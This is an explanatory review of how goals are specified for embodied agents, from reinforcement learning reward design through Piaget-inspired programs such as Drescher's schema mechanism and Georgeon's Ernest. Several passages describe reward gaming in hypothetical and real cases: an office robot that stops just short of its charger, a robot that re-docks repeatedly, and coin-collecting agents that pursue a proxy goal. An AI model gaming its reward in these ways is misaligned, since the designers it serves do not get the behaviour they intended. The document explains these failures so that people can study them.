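# Specifying goals for embodied agents without a predefined success criterion

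## Reward, affordances and Piaget's account of learning

An embodied agent is a robot or simulated creature that learns and acts through a body. It can sense and move, and what it senses next depends on what it has just done. Its designers usually write down a test of success in advance and train the agent until it passes. Most researchers do this with reinforcement learning, where the test is a number, called the reward, that the agent learns to collect. A smaller tradition, which goes back to the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget's studies of infants, starts from the fact that infants develop goals without being given a task. An infant has a body, a few things it can already do, and surroundings that let it do some of them, and out of these it comes to pursue particular things. Whether a machine could get its goals in the same way is an open question, and so is whether anyone could then tell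 if it had gone wrong. These questions matter in practice because rewards are hard to write, and agents often learn something other than what their designers meant.

### The reinforcement learning loop

One example is a small wheeled robot that works in an office and should keep its own battery charged. At each tick of its clock, it observes the state (where it is, where the walls are and how full the battery is) and picks an action, such as driving forward or turning left. It then observes the next state and a single number, the reward. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes this basic cycle. The robot's rule for picking actions is its policy, written π. A policy may always give the same action in the same state, or it may assign probabilities to the actions and draw one.

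The robot is not after the next reward alone. It learns to maximise the return, the sum of all the rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives twenty steps from now adds about 0.12 to the return. With γ at 0.99 it adds about 0.82, so a robot twenty steps from its charger has far more reason to go there. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes an agent with γ near 1 as more far-sighted in this sense. Because outcomes depend partly on chance, the agent maximises the expected return, which is an average over the possible outcomes. Many algorithms do this by learning a value for each state, an estimate of the reward the agent will collect from that state onwards. A corridor that leads to the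 charger therefore gets a high value even though the agent receives no reward in the corridor itself.

The success criterion enters only through the rule that produces the reward. The designer writes this rule, R(s, a), before the robot moves, and it assigns a number to each pair of state and action. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that adding rewards to the record of a run is "just a formalism", because the states and actions already determine them. Anyone with the rule and a log of the robot's movements could fill in every reward afterwards. The rewards therefore add no information about the office, only the designer's judgment of what happened there. In the notation of *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), the return J(ξ, R) depends on both the trajectory ξ, which is the sequence of states and actions, and the chosen rule R, so changing R can turn a good afternoon's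 driving into a bad one. The agent has no access to the rule or to the designer's reasons for choosing it. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, rewards come from the environment, which is everything outside the agent, so the agent encounters the designer's wishes as part of the world.

A simple reward rule can sometimes specify a goal exactly. In lecture slides on reward design, Knox describes an agent on a grid that should reach a goal cell in the shortest average time. A reward of −1 for every step until it arrives is correct, because the return is then minus the number of steps. Other rules rank individual outcomes as a person would but rank policies differently. Suppose a successful run returns 10, standing idle returns 0 and a crash returns −50. A policy that succeeds nine times in ten and crashes the tenth has an expected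 return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. This ranks it above standing idle, which in Knox's example does not match the ranking of the human whom the agent serves.

Reward specification is the problem of writing a reward that captures what the designer wants. It is hard because the reward has to rank every course of action the agent might find, including those the designer never considered.

Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated reward in a way that defeats its purpose. If the rule rewards the office robot for standing at the charger, the robot may park there with its contacts a centimetre short of the socket and so fail to charge. The fault is in the rule, because the robot has done what the rule rewards.

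Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the reward rule is faultless. The agent competently pursues an unintended goal, called a proxy goal, in new situations, after training in which nobody could have distinguished it from the intended one. If the charger stood under a lamp throughout training, the robot may have learned to drive to lamps and would still have scored perfectly. In the best-known real case, agents trained to collect a coin that always lay at the end of a video-game level kept running to the end after the experimenters moved the coin. A better rule fixes specification gaming, but it is much less clear whether it helps with misgeneralisation, where the reward was already correct at every step of training.

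### What surroundings afford

Goals that don't come from a rule about the state of the world might instead come from what the agent can do. The American psychologist James Gibson, in *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on visual perception, coined the noun "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal, for good or ill. A surface affords standing if it is nearly level, nearly flat, large enough and rigid enough. All four properties have to be measured relative to the animal. A pond supports a water bug but not a person, and a seat at an adult's knee height is too high for a small child. To be graspable, an object must have opposite surfaces that are closer together than the span of the hand. A person can grasp a five-inch cube but not a ten-inch one, unless it has a handle. A person with bigger hands could grasp more of the same objects.

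An agent can also be wrong about an affordance. Whether it is wrong depends on the physical environment, so no reward is needed to show the error. Gibson describes crawling infants who pat a sturdy sheet of glass over a drop but will not crawl onto it, and adults who walk into a closed glass door because they mistake it for an open doorway.

Affordances do not give an agent a reason to act. Gibson took the idea from earlier psychologists, among them Kurt Lewin, who used the term "valence" for the pull or push that an object exerts on somebody with a need. On that older view, a postbox attracts a person only when they have a letter to post. Gibson argued instead that the postbox always affords posting letters, and that need determines only whether a person pays attention to it. He counted benefits and injuries as affordances (the brink of a cliff affords both walking along and falling off),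 but insisted that these are facts about things in relation to an observer, not feelings of pleasure or pain. A complete list of what the office affords the robot would therefore include docking, bumping, pushing chairs and falling down the stairs. Such a list narrows the range of possible goals, but the robot needs something else to choose among them.

### Schemes, and what happens when they fail

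Piaget's theory describes an agent that discovers what it can do and changes in the process. Piaget (1976) argued in *Piaget's Theory* that a child has to act on objects to know them, by pushing them, joining them and taking them apart. The unit of this practical knowledge is the scheme, which is whatever can be repeated and generalised in an action. The English version of that text keeps "schema" for a simplified image, such as a town map, but roboticists tend to write "schema" for both. In *Cognition, Construction of Knowledge, and Teaching*, the philosopher Ernst von Glasersfeld (1989) divides a scheme into three parts: recognition of a certain kind of situation, an activity associated with it, and the expectation of a certain result.

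Consider an infant who has just learned to pick up wooden blocks, which according to *Fetal Origin of Sensorimotor Behavior* would make it three to five months old or a little more. The situation is a thing within reach, the activity is to reach out and close one hand, and the expected result is the feel of something solid in the palm. Now a parent holds out a spoon. The infant grasps it in the same way. This is assimilation, dealing with a new situation by means of a scheme one already has. Piaget wrote it as a formula:

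(T + I) → AT + E

T is the existing structure, here the grasping scheme, and I is the new element, the spoon. E is whatever the scheme leaves out, such as the spoon's colour and its use for soup. AT is the scheme after it has taken in the spoon, where A is a coefficient greater than 1 that represents the scheme's strengthening through use. Piaget used this account to argue against stimulus-response psychology, claiming that a stimulus can produce a response only in an organism that already has a scheme to receive it.

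Then the parent holds out a beach ball. The infant reaches and closes its hand, but its fingers slide off. The infant does not feel what it expected. Von Glasersfeld calls this a perturbation, and it sets the stage for accommodation, in which the infant changes the scheme or forms a new one. The infant may open its hand wider, which will not help with the ball but will with a cup. Lancaster University's short glossary entry *Accommodation* uses this kind of adjustment as its example, and the review *The sticky mittens paradigm* dates the ability to match the grip to an object in advance to about seven or eight months. Or the infant may come to recognise things of that size as too big for one hand. It may use both hands, a skill that develops in the second half of the first year. Or the ball may roll away when the hand strikes it, to the infant's delight, and a pushing scheme begins. Von Glasersfeld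 describes a similar case, in which an infant shakes a spoon as if it were a rattle, hits the table by accident and takes up banging. Nobody, including the infant, had set banging as a goal. It came out of a failed attempt at something else, which is a large part of the theory's appeal to people who want machines to form their own goals.

Equilibration is the process by which schemes, after a disturbance, settle again into a state where they bring about what the agent expects of them. Di Paolo, Barandiaran and colleagues (2014), in *Learning to perceive in the sensorimotor approach*, restate it with Piaget's own notation, as a chain:

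A × A′ → B; B × B′ → C; … ; Z × Z′ → A

A is something the agent does, such as reaching, and A′ is the part of the surroundings that the action involves, such as the block. Together they lead to B, such as closing the hand, which needs its own counterpart B′, and so on until the chain returns to its start. Two kinds of disturbance can break the chain. An obstacle resists what the agent is doing, as the ball does, while a lacuna is a situation for which the agent has no response ready. The scheme then changes until the cycle closes again, and it may split, as when a baby who puts everything in its mouth comes to sort things into suckable and not suckable. For Di Paolo and colleagues, the closing of the cycle is itself the evaluation. They add that no agent can reach the limit of anticipating every possible disturbance.

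In *The Construction of Reality in the Child*, Piaget (1955) held that intelligence before speech aims only at success. Unlike in reinforcement learning, the test of success is part of the scheme. The infant's action succeeds if it produces the feel the infant expected and fails if it does not.

Failed expectations alone cannot explain learning, because an infant that did nothing and expected nothing would never have one. Von Glasersfeld's list of what the theory presupposes includes memory, the ability to compare, a tendency to look for recurrences and, last, some "elementary values", meaning that the organism has to like certain experiences better than others. In his example, the noise of the rattle is a *rewarding* noise. A designer who wants to build a Piagetian machine has to choose something to fill the role of these values, and much of the later argument is about that choice.

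Psychologists have also moved on from parts of the theory. Rutkowska, in *Reassessing Piaget's Theory of Sensorimotor Intelligence*, notes that Piaget and Gibson disagree about grasping. Gibson's followers think infants are attuned from the start to see solid, roughly hand-sized objects as graspable, whereas Piaget thought seeing and grasping begin unconnected and the child has to join them. Rutkowska finds the newer evidence closer to the view that some links exist before experience. She also doubts that failure drives development. In a 1982 study by Mounoud and Hauert, infants lifted trick objects that were lighter than they looked. At six to eight months, they treated the objects as normal and made a one-off adjustment. At nine or ten months, their arms flew up and they reacted as if something were wrong. By fourteen to sixteen months, they compensated quickly. Infants reorganised their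 lifting even though it already worked at the youngest age. If she is right, a machine that revised its schemes only when they failed would miss much of what infants do.

### Where the standard comes from

In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Banafsheh Rafiee and Richard Sutton (2026) separate two questions about any artificial system. The first is whether the agent evaluates its own behaviour. The second is whether the criteria of success and failure arise from the agent's own activity or are imposed from outside, for example by a designer's rule. Sutton helped to found reinforcement learning, but the paper borrows from enactivism, a school in cognitive science that traces an organism's norms to its need to keep itself going.

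Supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples labelled with the right answers, fails on both counts because the system needs human labels to tell whether its outputs are correct, and those labels also set the standard. Rafiee and Sutton say the same of large language models because these learn by imitating human text. That description is incomplete for current models, which developers also train by reinforcement learning, but the standards would still come from outside the system.

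In classical planning, a program searches for a sequence of steps that brings about stated conditions. Success is a check, usually yes or no, on whether those conditions hold, and the program doesn't assess its progress as it acts. A control system such as a thermostat continually measures its distance from a target and corrects itself, but it doesn't account for later effects. In reinforcement learning, the agent judges a whole course of behaviour by its results, including delayed ones. For example, a robot that drives away from a sunny window to reach its charger does worse for a while but better in the end, and its value estimates can reflect this.

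The methods can be roughly ranked by how far they let an agent evaluate itself, with reinforcement learning at the top. In all of them, however, the standards come from outside the agent, as labels, goal conditions, set points or reward functions. Rafiee and Sutton acknowledge that some research has reduced this dependence, through drives that reward an agent for improving its own predictions and methods by which agents construct goals from experience. They conclude that standards arising from the agent's own organisation have not yet been achieved.

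A learner based on Piaget's theory can still depend on a success criterion set by its designer. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Inspired by Piaget's Theory of Cognitive Development* (Hakimzadeh, Xue and Setoodeh, 2021) describes a learner made of trees of schemas. It accommodates by adding a branch when nothing in the tree is similar enough to the current state, and it assimilates by adjusting the weights on its branches. It averaged 197.2 out of a possible 200 on a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart. The agent builds its own trees, but it adjusts the weights in proportion to a reward the designer chose, which is one point for every step that the pole stays up.

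The paper does not settle one difficulty in the question about origins. Somebody writes every line of an artificial agent's code, including the code for any drive that is supposed to be its own. If "from the agent" means that no designer was involved, no machine will ever qualify, and it is doubtful that infants do, since evolution supplied their likes and dislikes. It is more useful to ask what the designer fixed and what that thing is about. Rafiee and Sutton leave open what self-maintenance would mean for an artificial agent, and the first candidate they list is the state of its battery.

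### One robot, three specifications

The office robot can get its interest in charging in at least three ways.

(a) *A reward for being at the charger.* The designer writes a rule that gives 1 whenever the robot's position is within a few centimetres of the charger and 0 otherwise. The designer fixes only this test on the state of the world, which requires some way to locate the robot and the charger. The robot works out the routes, the value of each corridor and when to set off. Once at the charger, it gains nothing by leaving. With γ at 0.95, staying there forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, the highest possible return. A designer who notices this will rewrite the rule to reward a full battery, or errands run on a full battery, and will then have to check the new version for loopholes. The designer is clearly the one who can judge the robot wrong, because he or she can compare its behaviour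 with the rule, and the rule with the intended goal.

(b) *A liking for the feel of charging.* Here the designer specifies interactions rather than places. Each interaction combines an action with its felt result, such as "drive forward and roll freely", "drive forward and bump" or "drive forward and feel current flow". The designer gives each one a number, its valence, perhaps 1 for rolling, −5 for bumping and 10 for current. (This is closer to Lewin's use of the word than to anything in Gibson.) The valences play the role that von Glasersfeld's elementary values played. The designer fixes the interactions and their valences, and the robot has to find out which sequences end in current. It has no notion of a charger, so a different socket or another robot's battery would do equally well. The high valence is also for the event of charging and not for being charged, so a robot that learned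 to break contact and dock again repeatedly would be following its valences perfectly. Many researchers would say that this is only a reward under another name, since under the "reward hypothesis" any goal amounts to maximising the sum of some number.

(c) *A drive to master whatever it can do.* Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, takes from psychology the distinction between behaviour that earns an outside reward, such as a high grade, and behaviour done for its own sake, and asks whether it makes sense for machines. For this robot, the designer writes a measure of progress, for instance how fast the robot is getting better at predicting the results of its actions. The measure includes neither the charger nor the feel of current. Docking is just one of the office's many affordances, along with pushing chairs and following people. The robot will practise docking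 while it is improving at it, but once it docks without error, the drive gives it no further reason to dock. Its battery may then run out while it is learning something else, such as how to open a door. The measure counts this as a loss only if the robot forecasts its progress far enough ahead to include the practice it would miss with a dead battery.

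## Drescher's schema mechanism, a program modelled on Piaget

The best-known attempt to turn Piaget's theory into a working program is the schema mechanism of Gary Drescher, a computer scientist at MIT. Drescher (1980), in *Suggestions for Genetic A. I*, sketched it as a model of how intelligence begins in infants. Drescher (1986), in *Genetic AI*, still called it partly specified and not yet implemented. He presented a working version in his doctoral thesis, *Made-up minds* (1989), which MIT Press published as a book in 1991. Ramstad (1993), in *A Constructivist Approach to Artificial Intelligence Reexamined*, rebuilt most of the program to find out whether the published ideas were enough to produce the published results. He worked from the thesis and the book, and Drescher answered some questions.

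### A hand and an eye on a grid

The program controls a simulated infant that cannot move from its place. The infant has a body, one hand and an eye, and its world is a flat grid of 7 by 7 cells. The hand can reach nine cells near the body. The eye sees a 5-by-5 square of cells, which it can shift around the grid, but it sees fine detail only in the five cells at the centre of that square. The grid also contains two objects that move on their own, each going to the next of four neighbouring positions about once every 200 time steps. Only one of them ever comes within reach.

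Drescher gave the infant ten actions. It can move its hand one cell in any of four directions, shift its eye in the same four directions, and open or close its hand. It senses the world through about 140 items, each either on or off. One item is on when the hand is in a particular cell, another when something touches the left side of the hand, where the fingers are, and another when the hand is holding something. The program has no information about what the items and actions mean, so at the start it has no more reason to connect the hand with touch than with sight.

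### How the program finds out what its actions do

Drescher's version of Piaget's scheme, the schema, has a context, an action and a result. One example is *something at the fingers / close the hand / holding something*. A schema is a prediction that the result should follow if the infant takes the action when the context holds. It isn't an instruction to the program. Each schema has a reliability, which is the fraction of times the result followed when the infant took the action in that context.

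The program begins with ten bare schemas, one for each action, with no context and no result. It then faces a difficulty. Most results follow an action only in the right circumstances, so until the program has identified the circumstances, the result looks like an accident. But it can't look for the circumstances of a result it hasn't noticed. Drescher's way round this is marginal attribution, which asks only whether a result is more common with the action than without it:

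P(result | action) / P(result | no action)

Suppose the infant moves its hand left 100 times, and the item for touch at the fingers switches on 12 of those times, a rate of 0.12. In 900 other actions, the item switches on 18 times, a rate of 0.02, because an object has drifted against the hand or the hand has arrived beside it from another direction. The first rate is six times the second, so Drescher's program creates a new schema, *(no context) / move hand left / touch at the fingers*. This is called a result spin-off. A program that looked only for dependable results would miss this link, because touch follows the action only 12 times in 100. Ramstad's version compares equal numbers of trials with and without the action, and it leaves out of the "without" count any change that a reliable schema already predicted.

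The program then looks for the context. For each item, it compares how often the schema succeeds when the item is on with how often it succeeds when the item is off. Closing the hand catches something only when there is something at the fingers, so the two rates soon differ for that item, and the program makes a context spin-off, a copy of the schema with the item added. The copy can still fail, because the infant may be touching its own body, which it can't pick up. In 16 of Ramstad's 20 runs, the program also formed schemas in which a particular texture at the fingers predicted a successful grasp, which let it tell graspable things from the body. After a spin-off, the original schema stays in memory but stops collecting statistics on the cases its copy covers.

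Schemas can be chained when the result of one supplies the context of the next, which makes composite actions possible. A composite action is defined by its outcome, such as "hand in the far left cell", and running it means following whichever chain of reliable schemas leads there from the present situation. Because the steps differ each time, Ramstad prefers the name "goal-directed action". In the 1991 book, the program creates a composite action for every new result it discovers, while in the thesis it does so only for results it can usually reach. Either way, Drescher did not have to list the possible goals, because the program derives them from what the infant has found it can do.

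Synthetic items represent things the infant can't currently sense. Suppose an object spends a quarter of its time at a certain spot, so looking there reveals it about a quarter of the time. No existing item distinguishes the successes from the failures, so the schema for looking there remains unreliable. But the successes come in runs, because if the object was there a moment ago, it is very probably there now. When a schema is unreliable overall but tends to succeed again after a success, the program creates a synthetic item that means "this schema would work now". The item switches on when the schema succeeds and off when it fails, and if nothing renews it for long enough, its state becomes unknown. While it is on and the eye is pointing elsewhere, the program has a record of something out of sight. Piaget thought infants had to construct the idea that objects go on existing when nobody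 is looking at them, and Drescher proposed the synthetic item as the way they do it.

### What corresponds to assimilation and accommodation

*The Construction of Reality in an AI* (Johnston, 2023), a review of programs in this tradition, gives the usual translation of Piaget's terms, in which schemes become data structures, and assimilation and accommodation become the algorithms that maintain them. In Drescher's program, assimilation is the use of an existing schema in any situation that satisfies its context. This fits Piaget's formula rather well, because the context lists only a few items, just as the grasping scheme applies whatever the colour of the spoon, and each use updates the schema's reliability. Accommodation is the creation of spin-offs, composite actions and synthetic items.

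Drescher's program follows Piaget less closely in other respects. For Piaget, a scheme changes because it meets resistance. In the program, a bare schema produces spin-offs even though it predicts nothing and so cannot fail. When a schema that does make a prediction fails, the only immediate effect is a small change in some counters. This difference may count in Drescher's favour if Rutkowska is right that infants reorganise skills that already work. The program also never adapts an existing schema to a new situation. An infant that meets a beach ball opens its hand wider, whereas the program keeps the old schema unchanged and adds another.

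The biggest difference between Piaget's schemes and Drescher's schemas concerns motivation. *Learning like a baby* (Guerin, 2011), a survey of programs that learn as infants do, describes Piaget's schemes as repeating whenever possible, so an infant that can grasp will grasp whenever it gets the chance. Drescher's schemas are beliefs about what would happen if an action were taken. Such beliefs don't motivate action, so he had to put the motivation elsewhere in the program.

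### Where the program's preferences come from

Drescher's schema mechanism uses a quantity called value, which Ramstad defines as a measure of how desirable a state is. It depends on the state itself and on which other states are within easy reach. The designer has to build in the desirability of the state itself by attaching a number, which Drescher calls primitive value, to an item. The program works out two other kinds of value. An item has instrumental value while it is a step towards something valuable that the program is currently pursuing. It has delegated value, which lasts longer, if valuable states tend to be within reach when the item is on.

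Suppose the designer attaches primitive value to a taste that the infant gets when a particular object touches its mouth. While the program is pursuing the taste, holding the object has instrumental value. If the program can usually get the taste when the object is near the hand, having the object there acquires delegated value, and the program may bring that about without going on to get the taste. Delegated value works much like the value that the office robot learned for the corridor leading to its charger. Both depend on an outside source, so nothing could acquire delegated value if the designer attached no primitive value to anything.

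Drescher's program alternates between periods of choosing schemas for their value and periods of experimenting with schemas it has recently created. This experimentation is an early form of intrinsic motivation, since what the program tries depends on its own history and not on any valued item. Drescher also wrote the preference for recent schemas into the program, but that preference isn't about any particular state of the world.

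Value apparently mattered little to what the program learned. The thesis and the book report the structures it built, but Ramstad points out that neither analyses how well it reached states of high value. He left value and the alternation out of his version and had the program choose among the ten actions at random. It still acquired most of the kinds of knowledge he was able to test for. Drescher's work is therefore good evidence that an agent needs no reward to learn what it is able to do. It provides very little evidence about whether an agent can come to have goals without reward, because the only goals that influenced the program got that influence from numbers the designer had set.

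There are likewise two standards of error. The first needs no success criterion: a schema is wrong if its result fails to follow, and a person can read the schema in the program's memory and test it. The second depends on the designer's values. If the infant spent a whole run waving its hand back and forth and predicted each movement correctly, no schema would be wrong, but the designer could still consider the time wasted.

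### What it learned and where it stopped

Drescher ran the program on a Connection Machine, a parallel computer, using more than four thousand processors for about a day. It first learned that closing the hand leaves the hand closed, then learned how to move the hand and the eye from cell to cell and how the image of an object shifts when the eye moves. In the run reported in the book, it found 55 of the 80 possible schemas for these image shifts. With composite actions, it learned to touch what it saw and to look at what it touched. It constructed synthetic items, including one for an object that could be felt at a given place and another for an object that could be seen there. It also formed schemas linking the two, so after feeling an object it could predict seeing it. Ramstad judged that the order of these achievements closely matched the order Piaget described.

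Ramstad sorted Drescher's results into 22 categories. Ten of them depended on composite actions, which his version could propose but not carry out, so the more impressive achievements went unchecked. His runs confirmed 11 of the other 12. The exception was a type of schema that the thesis and the book define differently, and schemas of the book's type did form. In all 20 runs, the program learned that closing the hand leaves it closed. In 19 it learned that this sometimes results in holding something, and in 18 it also learned that there should be something at the fingers. In nine runs it learned something Ramstad had not expected, that the hand should start out open. In his version, a closed hand springs open after three time steps, so an infant that tries to close a hand that is already closed may end up with an open one.

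Other knowledge depended on luck. The number of schemas about how the hand looks in detail as it moves ranged from 3 to 129 across runs, probably because in some runs the hand spent little time moving where the eye could see it clearly.

Memory limited all of these programs. Drescher's machine had room for about 3,600 schemas in the thesis and about 7,400 in the book. Ramstad allowed 3,600 schemas and 10,000 time steps, and 18 of his 20 runs filled their memory before the last step. Memory fills because every schema keeps a statistic for every item, so 3,600 schemas and 140 items require about half a million statistics. Each synthetic item the program creates adds another statistic to every schema. Contexts also grow by one item at a time, and the program never deletes the intermediate versions. Guerin concludes that the method could not have coped with a larger world, and that the small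 one was too simple to teach common sense.

One remedy is to limit which perceptions and actions the program uses for learning. In *Goal-dependent Learning*, a thesis chapter by Leonard Foner, the current goal sets this limit, for instance to eye movements alone. Goals then help with learning as well as acting, but this means something has to supply them early on.

### Two successors

*The Constructivist Learning Architecture* (Chaput, 2004) replaced Drescher's ever-growing list of schemas with self-organising maps. A self-organising map is a grid of units that each come to represent a typical pattern in the input, with similar patterns close together. The grid has a fixed size, so patterns compete for units. Chaput stacked the maps in levels, following the psychologist Leslie Cohen, who holds that infants build larger units out of smaller ones and fall back on the smaller ones when overloaded.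 According to Guerin, the architecture could arrive at a complex schema without storing every intermediate step, and it froze each level before starting on the next. It reproduced everything Drescher's program could do in the grid world.

Chaput then gave the system a foraging task, in which a robot had to find objects, drive to them and pick them up. The robot saw five sectors of 12 degrees each. If an object was one sector to the left of centre, a single left turn put it in the central sector but not in the exact middle. No sensor could detect this offset, and the object tended to drift out of the sector as the robot approached. The system built synthetic items for the situation and learned to turn twice at the start and then drive straight. It also coped with damage to its vision by falling back on simpler schemas.

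Guerin calls the foraging result impressive, and as a piece of learning it is. But the system learned to forage from delayed rewards. Chaput added an external reward to put the program's extensive knowledge of its surroundings to use.

Holmes and Isbell (2004), in *Schema Learning*, instead dropped action selection altogether. Their learner acts at random and only tries to predict what its sensors will register next. They found that Drescher's ratio overlooks many real effects. This could happen when several actions lead to the same reading, since the reading is then common without any one of them. Their learner creates a schema as soon as a reading has followed an action more than a set number of times, and the later search for context determines when the schema works. They also changed the synthetic items. Drescher's program estimates how long such an item will stay on from how long it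 has stayed on in the past, whereas theirs learns which actions switch it on and off.

They compared the two designs in three tiny artificial worlds where the sensors don't reveal the full state. The figures are the share of wrong predictions, averaged over ten runs of 10,000 steps.

| World | Revised, with synthetic items | Revised, without | Drescher's, with synthetic items | Drescher's, without |
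|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | 0.020 | 0.331 | 0.426 | 0.399 |
| Float/reset | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.140 | 0.139 |
| Modified float/reset | 0.007 | 0.128 | 0.299 | 0.315 |

In the flip world, Drescher's synthetic items made predictions slightly worse because the hidden state changed quickly and the items stayed on too long. He had designed them for objects that stay in place for a couple of hundred steps. In the float/reset world, randomness keeps every method's error above a certain minimum, so the design hardly matters.

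The revised learner was also tested on predicting recordings of Japanese speakers pronouncing two vowels. After learning stopped, 1.6 per cent of its predictions were wrong, compared with 30.3 per cent for a rule that always predicts no change. Although the revised method needed less computation than the original, Holmes and Isbell still had to switch off the synthetic items and limit each context to three conditions to keep this test manageable.

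### Whether Piaget is a sound basis for a program

A common complaint is that Piaget's terms are too vague to program. Rutkowska, for example, finds the scheme opaque as a mechanism because Piaget describes what lies behind behaviour almost entirely in terms of more behaviour. His account of early vision refers to "looking" and "directing the glance", but leaves out how the senses work or what they contribute. The history of the programs lends her some support. Johnston reports that researchers have used rules, subroutines, neural networks, self-organising maps and physics simulators as schemas, which suggests that programmers can find little guidance in the theory about which to choose.

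Rosenberg (1980), in *Piaget and Artificial Intelligence*, had already suggested that each field is strong where the other is weak, and that programming could supply the precision Piaget lacked. Drescher's definitions were precise enough for somebody else to rebuild most of the program and get most of the same results. However, his experiments test his own mechanism rather than Piaget's theory. Its success doesn't vindicate Piaget, and if it had failed, a follower of Piaget could have blamed Drescher's translation of the theory.

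The other complaint is that Piaget was wrong about infants. Rutkowska reviews work by Elizabeth Spelke and Renée Baillargeon, who credit young infants with knowledge of the physical world that Piaget thought took most of infancy to build. Spelke holds that infants divide what they see into objects by fixed principles, such as that an object holds together and keeps its shape. On that view, Drescher's program has to construct something that infants start with. Rutkowska does not fully accept this alternative, because it treats action as a mere sign of what the infant believes and explains little about how anything new develops. She thinks Piaget was still right to stress action, and cites work on robots in support.

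Guerin replies that a program does not have to be a faithful model of an infant. His survey admits any system that develops its own knowledge, whatever its relation to the psychology. He defends the approach on practical grounds, first that decades of attempts to write common sense into machines by hand had failed. His second argument, taken from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, is that a designer's concepts may not suit a machine with different sensors and limbs, and may not even be the concepts the designer really uses. Large language models have since picked up a good deal of common sense from text, which makes the first argument much weaker. Brooks's argument holds up better, because text written by people contains little about what a particular robot can do with its own body.

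If infants begin with some grasp of solid objects, as the newer findings suggest, their rapid progress is poor evidence that a machine could get as far from a blank start. Drescher's simulated infant did not have an entirely blank start either. Some of its items reported, without error, whether there was an object in a given cell, so Drescher had already done the work of turning light into objects.

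## Georgeon's agents, which value interactions rather than world states

Drescher's program could learn the effects of its actions without any reward, but its preferences were in a separate part of the program. Since at least 2009, Olivier Georgeon, a computer scientist in Lyon, has been building agents, most of them called Ernest, that use a single unit, the interaction, for both knowledge and preference. The designer gives each basic interaction a valence, just as the office robot's designer gave the feel of charging a positive one. The agent builds everything it later learns to do from these basic interactions.

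### Intending one interaction and enacting another

Georgeon's agents start each cycle by choosing an interaction they intend to enact, such as "move forward freely", whereas a reinforcement learning agent starts by observing the state of the world. The agent then receives the interaction that took place, which may be the intended one or a different one, such as "move forward and bump". Georgeon and Aha (2013) named this approach radical interactionism in *The Radical Interactionism Conceptual Commitment*. It replaces the separate notions of observation and action with the single notion of interaction.

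Hadfi (2018), in *Investigating Enactive Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, sets out the cycle formally. S is the set of states the world can be in, and I is the set of interactions. Two probabilities govern what happens when the agent intends interaction i while the world is in state s:

q(s′ | s, i) and p(e | s, i)

The first is the chance that the world moves to state s′. The second is the chance that the agent enacts e. The attempt succeeded if e is the same as i, and failed otherwise. The agent receives only e, so it never learns what s was. It therefore can't tell apart two corridors that feel alike until a later interaction turns out differently in one of them.

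Valences give the agent something to aim for. Georgeon, Marshall and Gay (2012), in *Interactional Motivation in artificial systems*, call this interactional motivation, because the agent selects a behaviour for the sake of enacting it and not for the value of its outcome. The IDEAL Course's online teaching page, *Interactional motivation in agents and robots*, uses food as an example. To make a reinforcement learning agent seek food, the designer has to specify the states of the world in which it has reached food and reward it in those states. For one of Georgeon's agents, the designer instead defines an interaction called eating, which consists of biting and tasting something good, and gives it a positive valence. The designer doesn't list which things are edible, and the agent finds a new food when it bites something new that tastes good.

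This flexibility also means that a poison that tasted good would count as food, and the agent could discover the mistake only if the poison later led to an interaction with a negative valence. A simulation also still needs a list of edible things, but in the world's code instead of the agent's. Someone, usually the same designer, has to write the code that decides which squares return a good taste. In the simulation in *Autonomous object modeling and exploiting* (Gay, Mille and Cordier, 2017), for example, the agent eats whenever it moves over an element that the program counts as edible. A physical robot with a chemical sensor could do without such a list, because the sensor would determine what tastes good.

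The simplest agent of this kind, an exercise in the course hosted by the LIRIS laboratory in Lyon, fits into sixteen lines of code. It can try two interactions, one with a valence of −1 and one with a valence of 1. After each attempt the agent is either "pained" or "pleased". It switches interactions when pained and repeats the same one when pleased, so it stays forever with the first one that pleases it.

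### How the agent builds longer sequences

A more capable agent must learn that some disliked interactions lead to liked ones. *An intrinsically-motivated schema mechanism to model and simulate emergent cognition* (Georgeon and Ritter, 2011) describes how Ernest learns this. Ernest begins with a few primitive interactions and no knowledge of how they follow one another, so at first it acts at random.

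Ernest keeps a short-term memory of what it has just completed. At the start of each cycle, it searches its long-term memory for sequences that begin the same way. Each sequence it finds adds to the score of whatever came next in that sequence. The amount added is the number of times Ernest has met the sequence, multiplied by the valence of what came next. Ernest then tries the option with the highest total score.

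After acting, Ernest stores a pair made of an interaction in its short-term memory followed by the one it has just enacted. If the pair is already in memory, Ernest adds one to its count. The pair is a composite interaction, and its valence is the sum of the valences of its parts. A composite interaction can itself be half of a new pair, so Ernest can build long sequences by repeated pairing.

Ernest must encounter a composite interaction a set number of times (four in these experiments) before it will attempt the whole sequence as one move. Until then, a composite interaction with a positive valence counts toward choosing its first step. Once Ernest starts a whole sequence, it doesn't weigh the valences again at each step, so it can go through a first step with a negative valence to reach a second with a positive one.

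One decision in a recorded run shows how the voting works. By its 56th cycle, Ernest had just touched an empty square and moved into it. Its memory held one sequence in which moving forward came next and succeeded, worth 5, and another in which moving forward ended in a bump, worth −5, so the total for moving forward was 0. Turning had a total of −2, and touching had no votes, so it received 0 by default. Ernest chose at random between moving forward and touching, moved forward and hit a wall.

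A simplified case shows what the valences commit the agent to. Suppose that moving forward is worth 5, turning −1 and bumping −10, and that Ernest knows a turn will leave it facing open space. Turning and then moving is worth −1 + 5 = 4. If p is the chance of a wall ahead, trying to move straight on is worth on average

5(1 − p) − 10p = 5 − 15p

This is more than 4 only if p is below 1/15. An agent with these valences should turn away from a square unless it is at least 93 per cent sure that the square is clear. If the designer halves the penalty for bumping, the limit on p rises to 1/10. The three valences therefore determine how much risk the agent should take, even though the designer never wrote a rule about it.

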